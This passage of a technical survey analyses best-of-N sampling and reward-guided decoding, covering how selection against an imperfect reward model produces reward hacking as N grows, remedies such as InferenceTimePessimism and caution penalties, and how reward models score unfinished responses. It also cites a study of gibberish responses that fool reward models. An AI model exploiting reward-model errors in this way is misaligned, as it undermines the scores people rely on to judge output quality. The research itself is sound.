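Sriraman and Block also prove that every algorithm has cases where its regret is at least on the order of the smallest possible value of M · ε + E_M. Well-tuned best-of-N therefore comes within a logarithmic factor of the optimum. The proof assumes that the base model gives each individual response zero probability, which is never exactly true of a language model but is a fair approximation for long responses.

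Reward hacking also shows up in the win rate. In the table above, true rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the mean true reward of the top-scored response is almost exactly its win rate. The win rate therefore also peaks at N = 31 and then collapses.

A small change to the example shows how both papers can be right. If the bad responses have a true reward of −100 instead of 0, with everything else unchanged, they still lose to ordinary responses, so the win rates, the pairwise error and the best N by win rate stay the same. But the mean true reward is now 0.40 for a single sample, 0.47 for N = 2 and about −2.1 for N = 31, so the best N by this measure is 2. The MSE changes too, from 0.001 to about 10.

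Huang and colleagues' hard examples for best-of-N depend on this kind of case. Sriraman and Block point out that those examples change the true reward on a small set of improbable, high-stakes responses, which barely affects the win rate. The papers also define coverage differently (C versus E_M), largely because of their choice of error measure. When rewards are simply right or wrong, mean reward and win rate are equivalent up to a constant, and both papers find that tuned best-of-N is close to optimal.

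Many public benchmarks compute the win rate against a stronger model, such as GPT-4, rather than the base model. Sriraman and Block extend their theorem to this setting, but the error term is multiplied by the largest ratio of the stronger model's probability for a response to the base model's. If the two models are very different, that ratio could be so large that the theorem no longer guarantees anything useful.

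### Accuracy against N in experiments

The rise and fall was known before anyone proved these theorems. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, first released in 2022, and later papers cite their curves as the standard example. Because they had no true reward to measure, they used one fixed reward model in its place and trained other reward models on its preferences. Researchers still use this method, which lets them plot "true" reward for any N without human annotators.

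Khalaf and colleagues use the same design. Their base model is Pythia 1.4B, a small open model fine-tuned to follow instructions, and they treat scores from AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, as the true reward. They trained much smaller reward models, with 44 million parameters, on 10,000 to 80,000 preference labels from AlpacaRM. In some runs they flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. Each small model then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, the true reward rose with N and later fell. In others, selecting responses by the small model's scores lowered the true reward from the start, so it was best not to search at all.

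In a separate test, Khalaf and colleagues constructed the reward error themselves. They used Pythia 1.4B to generate 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt, then set the true reward equal to the score except among the top-scored responses, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. The true reward of best-of-N again rose and then fell as N increased. This illustrates the mechanism but does not show how common such errors are, because they deliberately placed the error among the responses best-of-N tends to select.

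Khalaf and colleagues also present a theorem that, as N increases, the mean true reward either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. They call this the inevitability of reward hacking, although the theorem also allows for steady improvement. They state it for every bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose the true reward is 1 for the lower half of the scores, 0 from there to the 99th percentile, 1 from there to the 99.999th percentile and 0 above. Best-of-N then has a mean true reward of 0.51 at N = 1, 0.10 at N = 10, 0.99 at N = 1,000 and almost 0 at N = 1,000,000, so the curve turns twice. The theorem holds when the true reward changes direction at most once from the lowest score to the highest. This condition is plausible for many reward models, but a developer who sees accuracy dip at a moderate N cannot be sure that it will keep falling.

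Huang and colleagues tested much larger values of N with stronger models. They sampled about 20,000 answers to each of roughly a thousand problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and simulated best-of-N by drawing repeatedly from those answers. With the 1.4-billion-parameter OASST reward model, accuracy rose and then fell as N increased. At N = 8,192, it was between 3% and 12% lower, in relative terms, than the accuracy of a single sample, depending on the base model.

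With ArmoRM, a larger reward model built on Llama 3 8B, the same search improved accuracy by between 6% and 64%. To see why, Huang and colleagues plotted the scores of right and wrong answers that Gemma 2 2B had written to one problem. ArmoRM's highest score for a wrong answer was below its highest score for a right answer, so a larger N could only help on that problem. This result comes from a single prompt, but it fits the ten-response example, in which only mistakes near the top could harm a large search.

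Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the decline on three tasks, with Llama 3.2 3B Instruct as the base model and OASST as the reward model. By N = 512, accuracy had fallen from a peak of 79.3% to 71.5% on GSM8K, from 11.5% to 8.5% on MATH-500 (a set of competition problems), and from 17.3% to 1.7% on difficult reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. They also found that OASST did better on GSM8K than two newer reward models with about a billion parameters or fewer, so it was not an especially poor choice for its size.

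These curves average over many prompts, and the best N may differ between prompts. In the rare-error example, the best N is about 10 for a prompt with 1% bad responses and about 316 for a prompt with 0.001%. Using N = 31 for both gives a mean true reward of 0.71 on the first prompt and 0.97 on the second, compared with 0.82 and 0.99 at each prompt's best N. Huang and colleagues note that in practice it may be impossible to know where the decline begins, especially for each prompt separately.

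### Remedies that limit the pull of high scores

The obvious remedy is to choose N well, which is the baseline any other remedy has to beat. This requires some prompts for which the developer can measure true quality. In best-of-N, a larger N finds more good responses but also relies more on the top of the reward model's ranking. Three of the following methods separate these two effects, so that extra candidates do no harm. The fourth lowers the scores of suspicious responses.

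**InferenceTimePessimism** is the method of Huang and colleagues. It replaces the exponential of the reward-tilted distribution with a straight line. The probability of a response becomes

p(y | x) · max(0, r(x, y) − τ) / β

where β sets the strength of the restraint and the threshold τ makes the probabilities add up to one. Responses that score below τ drop out, and above τ the multiplier grows only in proportion to the score. The procedure has three steps:

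1. Draw N responses from the base model and score them.
2. Find the τ at which the multipliers of these N responses average 1.
3. Go through the responses in turn and accept each with probability equal to its multiplier divided by the largest multiplier possible. Return the first one accepted.

If it accepts none, the theoretical version returns an ordinary sample, while the experiments fall back on best-of-N.

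The largest possible multiplier depends on β but not on N, which stops the decline. In the running example with β = 0.003, the threshold is about 0.92 and the top multiplier is about 25. Bad responses then make up about 2.5% of the output whether N is a thousand or a million, and the mean true reward is 0.95, a little above the 0.94 of best-of-31. Huang and colleagues prove that with the right β the method matches their lower bound up to a constant. But the right β is proportional to √(MSE/C), and a developer usually knows neither the MSE nor C. The number of samples needed grows with 1/β, and as the MSE shrinks, it grows somewhat faster than the best N for best-of-N.

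The following GSM8K results are relative changes in accuracy compared with a single sample. Both methods had a budget of 8,192 responses.

| Base model | OASST, best-of-N | OASST, pessimism | ArmoRM, best-of-N | ArmoRM, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Llama 3 3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |
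| Mistral 7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |

Pessimism turns the losses with OASST into small gains, two of which are within the margin of error. With ArmoRM, best-of-N does not decline, and pessimism loses part of the improvement. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may be too conservative when a reward model already underrates its mistakes. The comparison also favours pessimism, because it used its best β while best-of-N had to use all 8,192 candidates. When N is also tuned, Huang and colleagues find that the methods perform about equally, which they attribute to right-or-wrong rewards. Sriraman and Block read the same experiments as mostly favouring tuned best-of-N, either in accuracy or in the number of samples.

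**E_M-regularised best-of-N**, from Sriraman and Block, is simpler. It draws N responses, keeps the fraction 1/M with the highest scores, and returns one of these at random. With N = 1,000 and M = 20, it picks at random from the top 50. No response can become more than about M times as likely as under the base model, however large N is. The regret in win rate is at most of order E_M + M · ε + 1/N, so the guarantee always improves as N grows. In the running example, M = 20 keeps the share of bad responses at about 2% and gives a mean true reward of 0.956.

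The developer now has to choose M instead of N, with the same trade-off and missing information. With M = 500, half of the output in the example is bad. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-N to remain the dominant method where performance doesn't need to hold up as N grows. They also prove that InferenceTimePessimism can do arbitrarily worse than their method by win rate. They report no experiments, so it is unknown whether picking randomly from the top group noticeably hurts performance with real reward models.

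**Soft Best-of-N** draws N responses and returns one with probability proportional to exp(r/β), instead of always returning the highest-scoring one. A small β gives ordinary best-of-N, and a very large β gives a random pick. As N grows, the output approaches the reward-tilted distribution. In the running example with 1/β = 31, 3% of responses in this limit are bad and the mean true reward is 0.94, the same as best-of-N at its best N.

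Exponential weighting protects less well than linear weighting when an overrated response scores far above the rest. Suppose that a response with a one-in-a-million chance of being generated scores 1 and all others score 0. With β = 1/14, the tilted distribution returns that response more than half the time, while InferenceTimePessimism with the same β makes it only 15 times as likely as it was under the original model. Soft Best-of-N cannot multiply a probability by more than N either, so the difference matters only in very large searches. Huang and colleagues also object that, with the usual KL penalty, no choice of β can guarantee the optimal regret in every case.

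Khalaf and colleagues propose a procedure called HedgeTune for setting β. It takes a sample of responses with both a score and a true reward, converts the scores into percentiles, and solves for the setting at which the mean true reward stops rising. For Soft Best-of-N, this is where score percentile and true reward have zero covariance among the responses the method selects. Lowering β helps as long as higher-scored responses within that selection are still better on average. The true rewards can come from a judge that is too expensive to use on every request, such as a larger reward model, but then the judge's errors limit how well β can be set.

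In the hand-built test, where the scores were misleading in the top 5%, tuned Soft Best-of-N earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N from about N = 50 onwards. With the trained reward models, it reached the peak of the best-of-N curve and stayed there, but did not exceed the peak by enough to justify the extra parameter for someone who can tune N. The true rewards that HedgeTune needs are also enough to choose N directly, and one version of HedgeTune does this. Soft Best-of-N is more useful when N is fixed for some other reason and is too large.

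**Caution**, the proposal of Yu and colleagues, changes the scores and leaves the selection rule alone. The three methods above treat all responses with the same score alike. Caution tries to tell which high scores are untrustworthy, on the theory that a reward model is least reliable on text unlike the text it has seen. The developer samples responses from the base model to a set of training prompts and runs them through the reward model. A small second network learns to predict the reward model's internal activations at one layer. On familiar kinds of text its predictions are accurate, and on unusual text they tend to be poor. During search each candidate's score becomes

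r(x, y) − w · (squared prediction error)

and best-of-N picks the highest result. The idea inverts a technique from reinforcement learning called curiosity, which rewards an agent for reaching situations where its predictions fail.

Training the predictor requires no labels, but the developer needs access to the reward model's activations and has to choose the weight w. Yu and colleagues estimate that scoring a candidate this way takes about as much compute as running the reward model alone. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, so the other two tasks test how well it generalizes.

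| Accuracy with Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone, best N | 79.3% | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| Reward model alone, N = 512 | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with caution, N = 512 | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Prediction error alone, N = 512 | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution at N = 512 gives higher accuracy than the reward model alone at its best N. None of the other remedies clearly does this in its own experiments. The gain depends on the penalty's weight in the combined score. When Yu and colleagues set the weight to 20%, accuracy at N = 512 was 72.5%, little better than without the penalty, and it passed 80% only when the weight reached 60%. With a predictor trained on the outputs of a random network instead of the reward model's activations, accuracy at N = 512 never exceeded 75%.

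On the other two tasks, caution recovers only part of the loss. Stopping at the right N would have done better on both, with 11.5% against 10.1% on MATH-500 and 17.3% against 11.0% on BIG-Bench Hard. Also, if the base model often writes a kind of response that the reward model overrates, the predictor learns that kind too, so the method doesn't penalize it.

In the last row of the table, the selection ignores the reward model's score and returns the candidate with the smallest prediction error, which is roughly the most typical one. This alone reaches 80.3% on GSM8K, within a point of the combination, and it beats the combination on both other tasks at N = 512. Most of the benefit in these experiments therefore seems to come from preferring typical answers, and on the unfamiliar tasks, including OASST's scores made the results worse at this N. A stronger reward model's scores might well help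 more.

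## Why reward models misjudge unfinished responses

Search methods other than best-of-N need scores for prefixes, but the training data of an outcome reward model contain no judgements of unfinished text.

### What training leaves undetermined

The usual training loss compares only the scores of complete responses, so changing a reward model's score for a prefix wouldn't change the loss. In *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) state a theorem that a reward model can minimise this loss and still give prefixes arbitrary scores.

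Their proof writes the score of a response as a sum of contributions from its T tokens:

r(x, y) = c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T

The score of a prefix is the sum of its tokens' contributions. Training constrains only the full response's score, and many sets of contributions add up to the same score. If a three-token response scores 3, its tokens could contribute 1, 1 and 1, which gives prefix scores of 1 and 2, or 10, −10 and 3, which gives prefix scores of 10 and 0.

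In the extreme case that Rashid and colleagues describe, every prefix scores zero and the last token contributes the whole reward. ARGS adds w · r to the base model's score for each candidate token, so if r is zero for every candidate, the base model's score alone determines the choice. In a response of 128 tokens, the reward would not affect the first 127 choices, even though the search would still run the reward model on ten candidates each time.

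Arbitrary scores can push the search in the wrong direction, whereas zero scores do no harm. If ARGS samples tokens using log-probabilities and a reward weight of 1.5, an unfounded two-point gap between two candidates' scores multiplies the odds of choosing the higher-scoring one over the other by e³, or about 20.

### How trained reward models score prefixes

The theorem concerns the scores the loss allows, which may differ from those training produces. A reward model computes all its scores with the same weights, so what it learns from complete responses partly carries over to prefixes. If it gives low scores to insulting responses, it will probably give a low score to a prefix that contains an insult.

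Experiments with ARGS suggest that this carry-over exists but is unreliable. Rashid and colleagues used ARGS to guide GPT2-large, a small language model, in summarising Reddit posts. A separate reward model for complete responses gave these summaries an average reward of 1.57, compared with −0.11 for summaries from ordinary sampling. Arbitrary prefix scores would probably not produce such a gain, but part of it may come from ARGS also choosing tokens greedily.

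Xie and colleagues found that ARGS lowered accuracy on the GSM8K word problems, from 54% to 45.5% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 61.5% to 55% for Llama 3.2 3B. The average reward fell too, even though the same reward model guided the search and scored the results. The prefix scores were probably higher for openings that led to responses with low final scores. Reward hacking is a less likely explanation because it would have raised the average reward. The guidance may also have been too strong for arithmetic, where one wrong token can ruin an answer.

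*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) reports a case close to the theorem's extreme. The study took nonsense responses that a Llama-based reward model scored very highly and cut them off at intervals of 256 tokens. Up to 1,792 tokens, their average score stayed below the 17.48 average for GPT-5's answers, but it then jumped from about 7 to over 30 by 2,048 tokens. Because these responses were adversarial, they don't show how often this happens with ordinary text.

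Rashid and colleagues also compared a reward model with human judges on 40 pairs of human-written summaries. They cut ten pairs at 25% of their length, ten at 50% and ten at 75%, and left ten whole. Two people chose the more promising summary in each pair. Leaving out ties, the reward model agreed with them on 50%, 43% and 50% of the pairs cut at those three lengths, and on 80% of the whole pairs. This fits the theorem, but it is weak evidence because there were at most ten pairs per length, and random guessing gets at least eight out of ten right about 5% of the time.

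### Agreement with preference labels

Xie and colleagues measured prefix scores on HH-RLHF. For N pairs of responses, they define the agreement rate at length t as

agreement(t) = (1/N) · Σ 1[ r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺ up to length t) > r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻ up to length t) ]

Outcome reward models reached a pairwise accuracy of only 57% at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens when both responses were cut to the same length and the labels still referred to the complete responses.

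These rates understate how well the reward models judge prefixes. Even on complete responses, the ARGS reward model matched only 74.58% of the HH-RLHF labels. The formula also counts a tie as a disagreement, and two responses that start with the same five tokens must tie. If 10% of pairs tied, an agreement rate of 57% would mean the reward model ordered 63% of the remaining pairs correctly.

A short prefix may also contain too little information to predict the label. Xie and colleagues had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 compare the prefixes as stand-ins for human judges. The two models' choices matched the labels on less than 45% of pairs at 5 tokens and less than 65% at 50 tokens. Ties probably explain why the 5-token figure is below chance. The reward models agreed with these stand-in judges on more than 65% of pairs at every length. Much of the reward models' disagreement with the labels at 5 tokens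 therefore probably arises because the prefix contains so little information about the rest of the response.

The score gap is the absolute difference between the scores of the two prefixes. It grew with prefix length, and faster for the larger reward model. UltraRM-13B reached 63% of its maximum gap at 15 tokens, while the much smaller DeBERTa needed 35. Xie and colleagues interpret the gap as the reward model's confidence. Because the gap doesn't show which prefix scored higher, a wider gap does not necessarily mean a more accurate ranking.

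Token-level guidance requires the reward model to make finer distinctions than either measure tests. The candidates at one step of ARGS differ only in their last token, whereas the two responses in a preference pair can differ from the first token onwards.

### The score consistency condition

Xie and colleagues propose a condition for prefix scores called score consistency. If one complete response scores at least as high as another, each of its prefixes must score at least as high as the other's prefix of the same length. They present a theorem that a reward model with this property can guide a search to the highest-scoring response, whether the search proceeds by tokens, chunks or sentences. They reason that every prefix of the highest-scoring response scores at least as high as any other prefix of the same length, so a search that always takes the highest-scoring prefix follows that response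 to its end.

A small example shows the problem with this argument. Suppose there are three possible responses of two tokens each:

| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| A C | 3 |
| B C | 2 |
| A D | 1 |

AC scores higher than BC, so the condition requires A to score at least as high as B. BC scores higher than AD, so B must also score at least as high as A. The two openings must therefore tie, and the score can't guide the choice between them. If the search picks B, it can no longer reach the best response. The proof shows that the right token is among the highest-scoring ones, then assumes the search picks it. That assumption holds only if there are no ties or if every tie breaks the right way.

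Under this condition, one opening can score higher than another only if its worst completion scores at least as high as the other's best. Almost any opening can lead to a good or a bad response, so this would rarely happen and ties would be very common. For responses of equal length, a reward model that gives every prefix a score of zero satisfies the condition, but decoding is then unguided, which is the case Rashid and colleagues warn about.

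A scorer that reliably finds AC must violate the condition. For example, scoring each opening by its best completion gives A a 3 and B a 2. This violates the condition because B scores lower than A even though BC scores higher than AD.

The exact decoding rule also violates the condition, because it depends on how likely each completion is. With β = 1, the value of B is e², or about 7.4. If the base model continues A with C half the time, the value of A is about 11.4 and the rule ranks A higher. If it does so only 10% of the time, the value of A is about 4.5 and the rule ranks B higher.

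The example also shows why 100% agreement is the wrong goal. Comparing the first tokens of the three responses gives three pairs. To agree on all of them, a scorer would have to rank A above B, B above A, and A above itself, so no scorer can agree on more than one of the three. A scorer that meets the consistency condition agrees on none, because it ties A with B. Xie and colleagues still expect a fully consistent reward model to reach 100%.

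HH-RLHF does not necessarily contain such contradictions, but 100% agreement on new pairs would still require predicting from a few tokens how each response will turn out. A more useful standard would be the highest agreement rate any scorer could reach from the same prefixes, which Xie and colleagues do not estimate. Even after they retrained reward models on prefixes, agreement reached only about 65% at 50 tokens. Such retraining may still be useful despite the flaw in the theorem.

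### Predicting the final score

Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, report results that make reward scores for partial responses look much more reliable. Their method, AdaSearch, is a blockwise search that tries more candidates for the early blocks. They tested how well a DeBERTa reward model's scores for partial responses predicted its scores for the complete ones, using Llama 3.1 8B's responses to 50 HH-RLHF prompts. They call DeBERTa a process reward model, but it was trained on ordinary human preference data.

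The Pearson correlation between partial and final scores rose from 0.51 after the first block to 0.97 after the third. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in reversed order, rose from 0.42 to 0.84. If there were no ties, 71% of pairs had the same order under both scores after one block, and 92% did after three.

| | Xie and colleagues | Quamar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
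| Compare prefix scores with | human preference for the complete response | the reward model's own final score |
| Prefix length | 5 to 50 tokens | 32 to 96 tokens, of at most 128 |
| Pairs in the same order | 57% to 60% | 71% to 92% |

The two sets of results are compatible. Suppose that the order of the prefix scores matches the final order in 71% of pairs, and that the final order matches the human label in 75%. If these matches are independent, the prefix order matches the label in

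0.71 × 0.75 + 0.29 × 0.25 ≈ 0.60

or about 60% of pairs, since two reversals cancel out. This is what Xie and colleagues found at 50 tokens.

Length explains much of the improvement between blocks, because after three of four blocks the prefix already contains about three quarters of the text that the reward model will score at the end. A high correlation between partial and final scores also doesn't show that the final scores are right. If a reward model overrates flattery in both prefixes and complete responses, its partial scores can predict its final scores very well and still mislead the search.

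Quamar and colleagues do not specify whether they calculated the correlations within each prompt or across all 50. This matters because some prompts may lead to higher scores than others, which would raise a pooled correlation without helping a search choose between responses to the same prompt. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) avoids this problem by calculating a separate correlation for each of 100 prompts from AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. Partial and final scores were positively correlated when a Mistral 7B reward model scored responses by Llama 3 8B Instruct.

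Qiu and colleagues argue that such correlations are not reliable enough for pruning. They tracked a reward model's score sentence by sentence and found that it fluctuated strongly, so a response with a low partial score could still finish with a very high one. Their two examples had both won a best-of-N search, and choosing winners favours responses whose scores rose late. The examples therefore show that such recoveries happen, but not how common they are. A positive average correlation still allows some large recoveries, and a search that prunes early will lose those responses.

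### Open outcomes and scoring errors

A prefix score can differ from the final score for two reasons. The outcome may still be open: an answer that begins "Some people believe" may go on to correct the belief or to endorse it. Or the scorer may judge the prefix badly, even given what the prefix reveals. For a prefix with score g, let m be the mean final reward over the base model's completions. The expected squared difference between g and the final reward is then

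E[ (g − r(x, y))² ] = (g − m)² + Var( r(x, y) )

with y drawn from those completions. The term (g − m)² is the scoring error, which a better scorer could remove. The variance measures how open the outcome is, and only more text can reduce it.

In the three-response example, suppose the base model continues A with C or D equally often. The final reward is 3 or 1, so the mean is 2 and the variance is 1. If a scorer gives A a 2, its scoring error is 0, but the score is always one point away from the final reward. If it gives A a 0, its scoring error is 4 and the expected squared difference from the final reward is 5.

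The exact decoding rule works even when a response's outcome is still undecided, because it needs only the average of the exponentiated reward over possible completions. Low agreement or correlation at short lengths therefore does not prove that the scorer is bad. One could measure the scoring error directly by sampling many completions of a prefix, averaging their final scores, and comparing that average with the prefix score.

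Comparing two scorers on the same prefixes also helps identify scoring error, because the outcomes are equally uncertain for both. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (2024) does this with partial solutions to mathematics problems. It reports AUROC, the probability that a solution that ends up correct scores higher than one that ends up incorrect. The AUROC of a standard reward model built on Codellama 7B varied erratically as the model was shown more of each solution. A reward model of the same size, trained with a Q-function (an estimate of future reward), improved steadily and was generally more accurate. At least part of the standard model's weakness was therefore scoring error.

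Studies that use only one scorer can't separate the two causes in this way. In *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025), a process reward model's scores halfway through a reasoning step explained 63% of the variance in its scores for the full step. The remaining 37% could come from either cause.

An accurate estimate also jumps when a new sentence settles something important, so fluctuating scores aren't necessarily errors. But if the base model writes the text, the mean m should show no overall trend as responses get longer, because its value at each prefix is the average of its values one token later. *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that longer prefixes tend to score higher. On base-model text, such a trend would be a scoring error. The error cancels out in comparisons between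 candidates of the same length, but it can favour longer candidates when lengths differ.

Sentence endings may cause a similar error. An outcome reward model scores a prefix that stops mid-sentence as if it were a complete response that breaks off, so a token that ends the sentence may score higher than one that continues it, even if continuing would lead to a better response. Li and colleagues found that on HH-RLHF, reward model accuracy on text cut at the end of a unit of meaning was close to accuracy on complete responses.

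## Training estimators that can score unfinished responses

Better training can reduce the scoring error on prefixes, but it can't remove the uncertainty about how an unfinished response will end. Researchers have tried four sources of training signal: preference labels copied onto truncated responses, the same labels filtered by another reward model, the final rewards of the base model's own completions, and the next-token probabilities of another language model. None of the resulting scores is quite the value V(x, s) that the exact decoding rule requires.

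### Preference labels on truncated pairs

Rashid and colleagues call their method Partial Alignment as Reward-Guided Sampling (PARGS). It takes ordinary preference pairs, cuts both responses after i tokens, and assumes that the prefix of the preferred response is the better prefix. The loss for length i is the usual one:

Lᵢ = −E[ log σ( r(x, sᵢ⁺) − r(x, sᵢ⁻) ) ]

where sᵢ⁺ and sᵢ⁻ are the first i tokens of the preferred and the rejected response. If one response is shorter, padding brings it to the length of the other. In practice, training uses a random sample of the possible cuts.

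Annotators never judged these prefixes, and Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that people would find such fragments hard to compare. The copied labels still carry information. If preferred responses open with a direct answer more often than rejected ones do, the reward model learns to score such openings higher. If an opening barely predicts which response is preferred, it appears about equally often in preferred and rejected responses, and the loss is lowest when its score is close to those of the openings it is compared with. Well-trained scores should therefore differ little early in a response, when there is little evidence to base them on, and so guide decoding only weakly at that stage.

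Rashid and colleagues state in a lemma that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough reward model, σ(r(s) − r(s′)) equals the probability that a response starting with s beats one starting with s′ in the distribution that produced the preference data.

This is slightly too strong, because one score per prefix can't represent every pattern of wins. Suppose prefix A's completions have a quality of 2, 4 or 9, B's 1, 6 or 8, and C's 3, 5 or 7, all equally likely, and the better response always wins. Then A beats B five times in nine, B beats C five times in nine, and C beats A five times in nine. No three scores can reproduce this cycle, however flexible the network that computes them. Single scores probably fit real data better than they fit this example, so the lemma may still be a fair approximation.

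A more practical limitation is that the probability refers to the preference data, not the base model. In the previous section's example, the responses AC, BC and AD score 3, 2 and 1. Suppose that responses starting with A continue with C 90% of the time in the data, but only 10% of the time when the base model writes them. Training on the data should put A about 0.8 points above B, because the reward model learns how the people or models who wrote the data tend to finish a response that starts with A. But the exact rule with β = 1 ranks B higher for this base model.

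The training pairs also seldom contain the comparison that decoding requires. At each step, the search compares prefixes that differ only in their last token. A preference pair provides such prefixes only when it is truncated right after the two responses first diverge, which is often at the first token. Pairs truncated later differ in many places, and the reward model has to generalise from these to single-token differences.

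### A decoder made from two policies

PARGS decodes like the stochastic version of ARGS, multiplying each candidate token's probability by exp(w · r). To relate this rule to RLHF, Rashid and colleagues define a separate reward-tilted distribution for each prefix length:

qᵢ(sᵢ) = p(sᵢ | x) · exp( w · r(x, sᵢ) ) / Zᵢ

The policy qᵢ is the one RLHF would aim for if responses always ended after i tokens. Dividing qᵢ(sᵢ) by qᵢ₋₁(sᵢ₋₁) gives the base model's probability of the next token, multiplied by exp(w · r(x, sᵢ)) and by factors that are the same for every candidate token. The decoder's next-token probabilities are therefore proportional to a ratio of two policies, one for prefixes of i tokens and one for prefixes of i − 1.

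With a single policy, the probability of a prefix equals the sum of the probabilities of its one-token extensions. The two policies here generally don't satisfy this condition, so the decoder doesn't sample from the RLHF target for complete responses. They do satisfy it if w · r is the logarithm of the exact value, and the method reduces to the exact rule.

The exact probabilities require a sum over exponentially many completions, but a learned value function can approximate that sum, so Rashid and colleagues overstate the case when they call the ratio a necessary trade-off. Their derivation also does not depend on how the reward model was trained, so the same ratio describes ARGS with its outcome reward model. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect better results from PARGS than from ARGS, and any evidence of an improvement has to come from experiments.

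### How PARGS performed

Rashid and colleagues compared the methods on 100 prompts per task. The base model was again GPT2-large for TL;DR, the Reddit summarisation task. For HH dialogue, it was Llama 2 7B, with a reward model about 20 times smaller. For UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions, it was Zephyr 7B, with a reward model of 1.3 billion parameters. The table also includes two methods that retrain the language model: PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, and DPO, which trains directly on the preference pairs. Rashid and colleagues scored the results with a reward model for complete responses, separate from the one that guided PARGS.

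| Average reward ± standard error | TL;DR | HH dialogue | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary top-k sampling | −0.11 ± 0.28 | −1.42 ± 0.21 | −0.18 ± 0.12 |
| Controlled Decoding | 0.32 ± 0.33 | −1.08 ± 0.21 | −0.04 ± 0.01 |
| ARGS | 1.57 ± 0.21 | −0.97 ± 0.19 | 0.01 ± 0.12 |
| PARGS, greedy | 2.06 ± 0.20 | −0.97 ± 0.18 | 0.21 ± 0.12 |
| PARGS, sampling | 2.36 ± 0.20 | −0.88 ± 0.19 | 0.21 ± 0.09 |
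| Best-of-10 | 2.2 ± 0.19 | 0.17 ± 0.18 | 1.15 ± 0.08 |
| DPO | 0.81 ± 0.26 | −0.79 ± 0.31 | −0.57 ± 0.09 |
| PPO | 2.41 ± 0.23 | not tested | not tested |

On TL;DR, PARGS clearly beat ARGS, matched PPO, and scored slightly higher than best-of-10. The averages for PARGS and best-of-10 overlap, but a prompt-by-prompt test favoured PARGS (p = 0.008). With GPT-4 as judge, PARGS won 73% of comparisons against ARGS and 55% against best-of-10.

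The result on HH dialogue is much weaker. PARGS's average reward was 0.09 points higher than ARGS's, with a standard error of about 0.27 for the difference if the two averages are independent. The prompt-by-prompt test gave p = 0.46. GPT-4 preferred PARGS in 49% of comparisons and ARGS in 40%. Best-of-10 averaged more than a point higher than both. It may have picked its responses with the same reward model that scored them, which would inflate its average, but GPT-4 also preferred it to PARGS, by 53% to 36%.

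The results on UltraFeedback fall in between. PARGS beat ARGS by 0.20 points (p = 0.04) and trailed best-of-10 by 0.94. In a small human evaluation on this task, with 20 judgements per comparison, PARGS beat ARGS nine times, tied ten times and lost once.

The fairest test of the training method is to compare greedy PARGS with ARGS, which is also greedy. Greedy PARGS scored 0.49 points higher on TL;DR and 0.20 higher on UltraFeedback, but no higher on HH dialogue. The settings mattered at least as much as the training method. In a separate test on the summarisation task with ten candidates, PARGS had an average reward of −0.02 at w = 0.5, 3.88 at w = 1.5 and 2.65 at w = 2.5. The main TL;DR result also used ten candidates and w = 1.5, and Rashid and colleagues don't explain why it was 2.36 rather than close to 3.88.

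The PARGS experiments also included translation from English to German, with Gemma 2B as both base model and reward model. On BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100, greedy decoding scored 31.7 ± 3.6, ARGS 29.4 ± 3.4, and greedy PARGS 33.2 ± 3.5. The error bars are wider than any of these differences, so the order could be due to chance. Each training pair for this task consists of a machine translation and a human correction of it, so the two versions often share a long opening before they diverge at the corrected word. Such pairs are much closer than ordinary preference pairs to the comparison the decoder has to make.

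### Filtering the labels with a second reward model

Xie and colleagues also train on truncated pairs, but they consider many of the copied labels unreliable. For each preference pair, their method, SP-PRM, first draws a random number k between 0 and 10, then cuts the pair at k random lengths between one token and the length of the longer response. Cutting at every token would use up the training budget on a few responses. With datasets of equal size, random cuts gave slightly better results than cutting at every token in nearly all of their comparisons.

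A second reward model, the reference, then scores both prefixes of every pair. It is an ordinary outcome reward model and can be larger than the one in training, for instance seven billion parameters against two billion. If it prefers the prefix of the rejected response, SP-PRM throws the pair away. If it agrees with the label, the pair stays, with a weight of 1/H, where

p = σ( |gap between the two reference scores| )

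H = −p · log p − (1 − p) · log(1 − p)

H is the entropy of the reference's implied preference, a measure of how uncertain that preference is. The weight is about 1.4 for a near tie, 2.7 for a gap of two points, 25 for five points and 2,000 for ten points, and it has no upper limit. Often this does little harm, because the model in training already gets pairs with large gaps right and their loss is tiny. But when the two models disagree about a pair with a very large gap, that pair can outweigh hundreds of others.

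SP-PRM uses the PARGS loss with these weights, but the filter changes what the scores estimate. Every pair that survives has the label that the reference would have given it, and the human labels determine only which pairs stay in the dataset. The new reward model therefore learns to copy the reference's ordering of prefixes, mostly where the final human judgment agrees with it. For example, if the reference overrates confident openings, the filter removes exactly those pairs in which a confident opening lost. SP-PRM's characteristic errors are therefore the reference's errors about prefixes, on which the reference was never trained. Xie and colleagues rely on their finding that outcome reward models often agree with GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 about prefixes.

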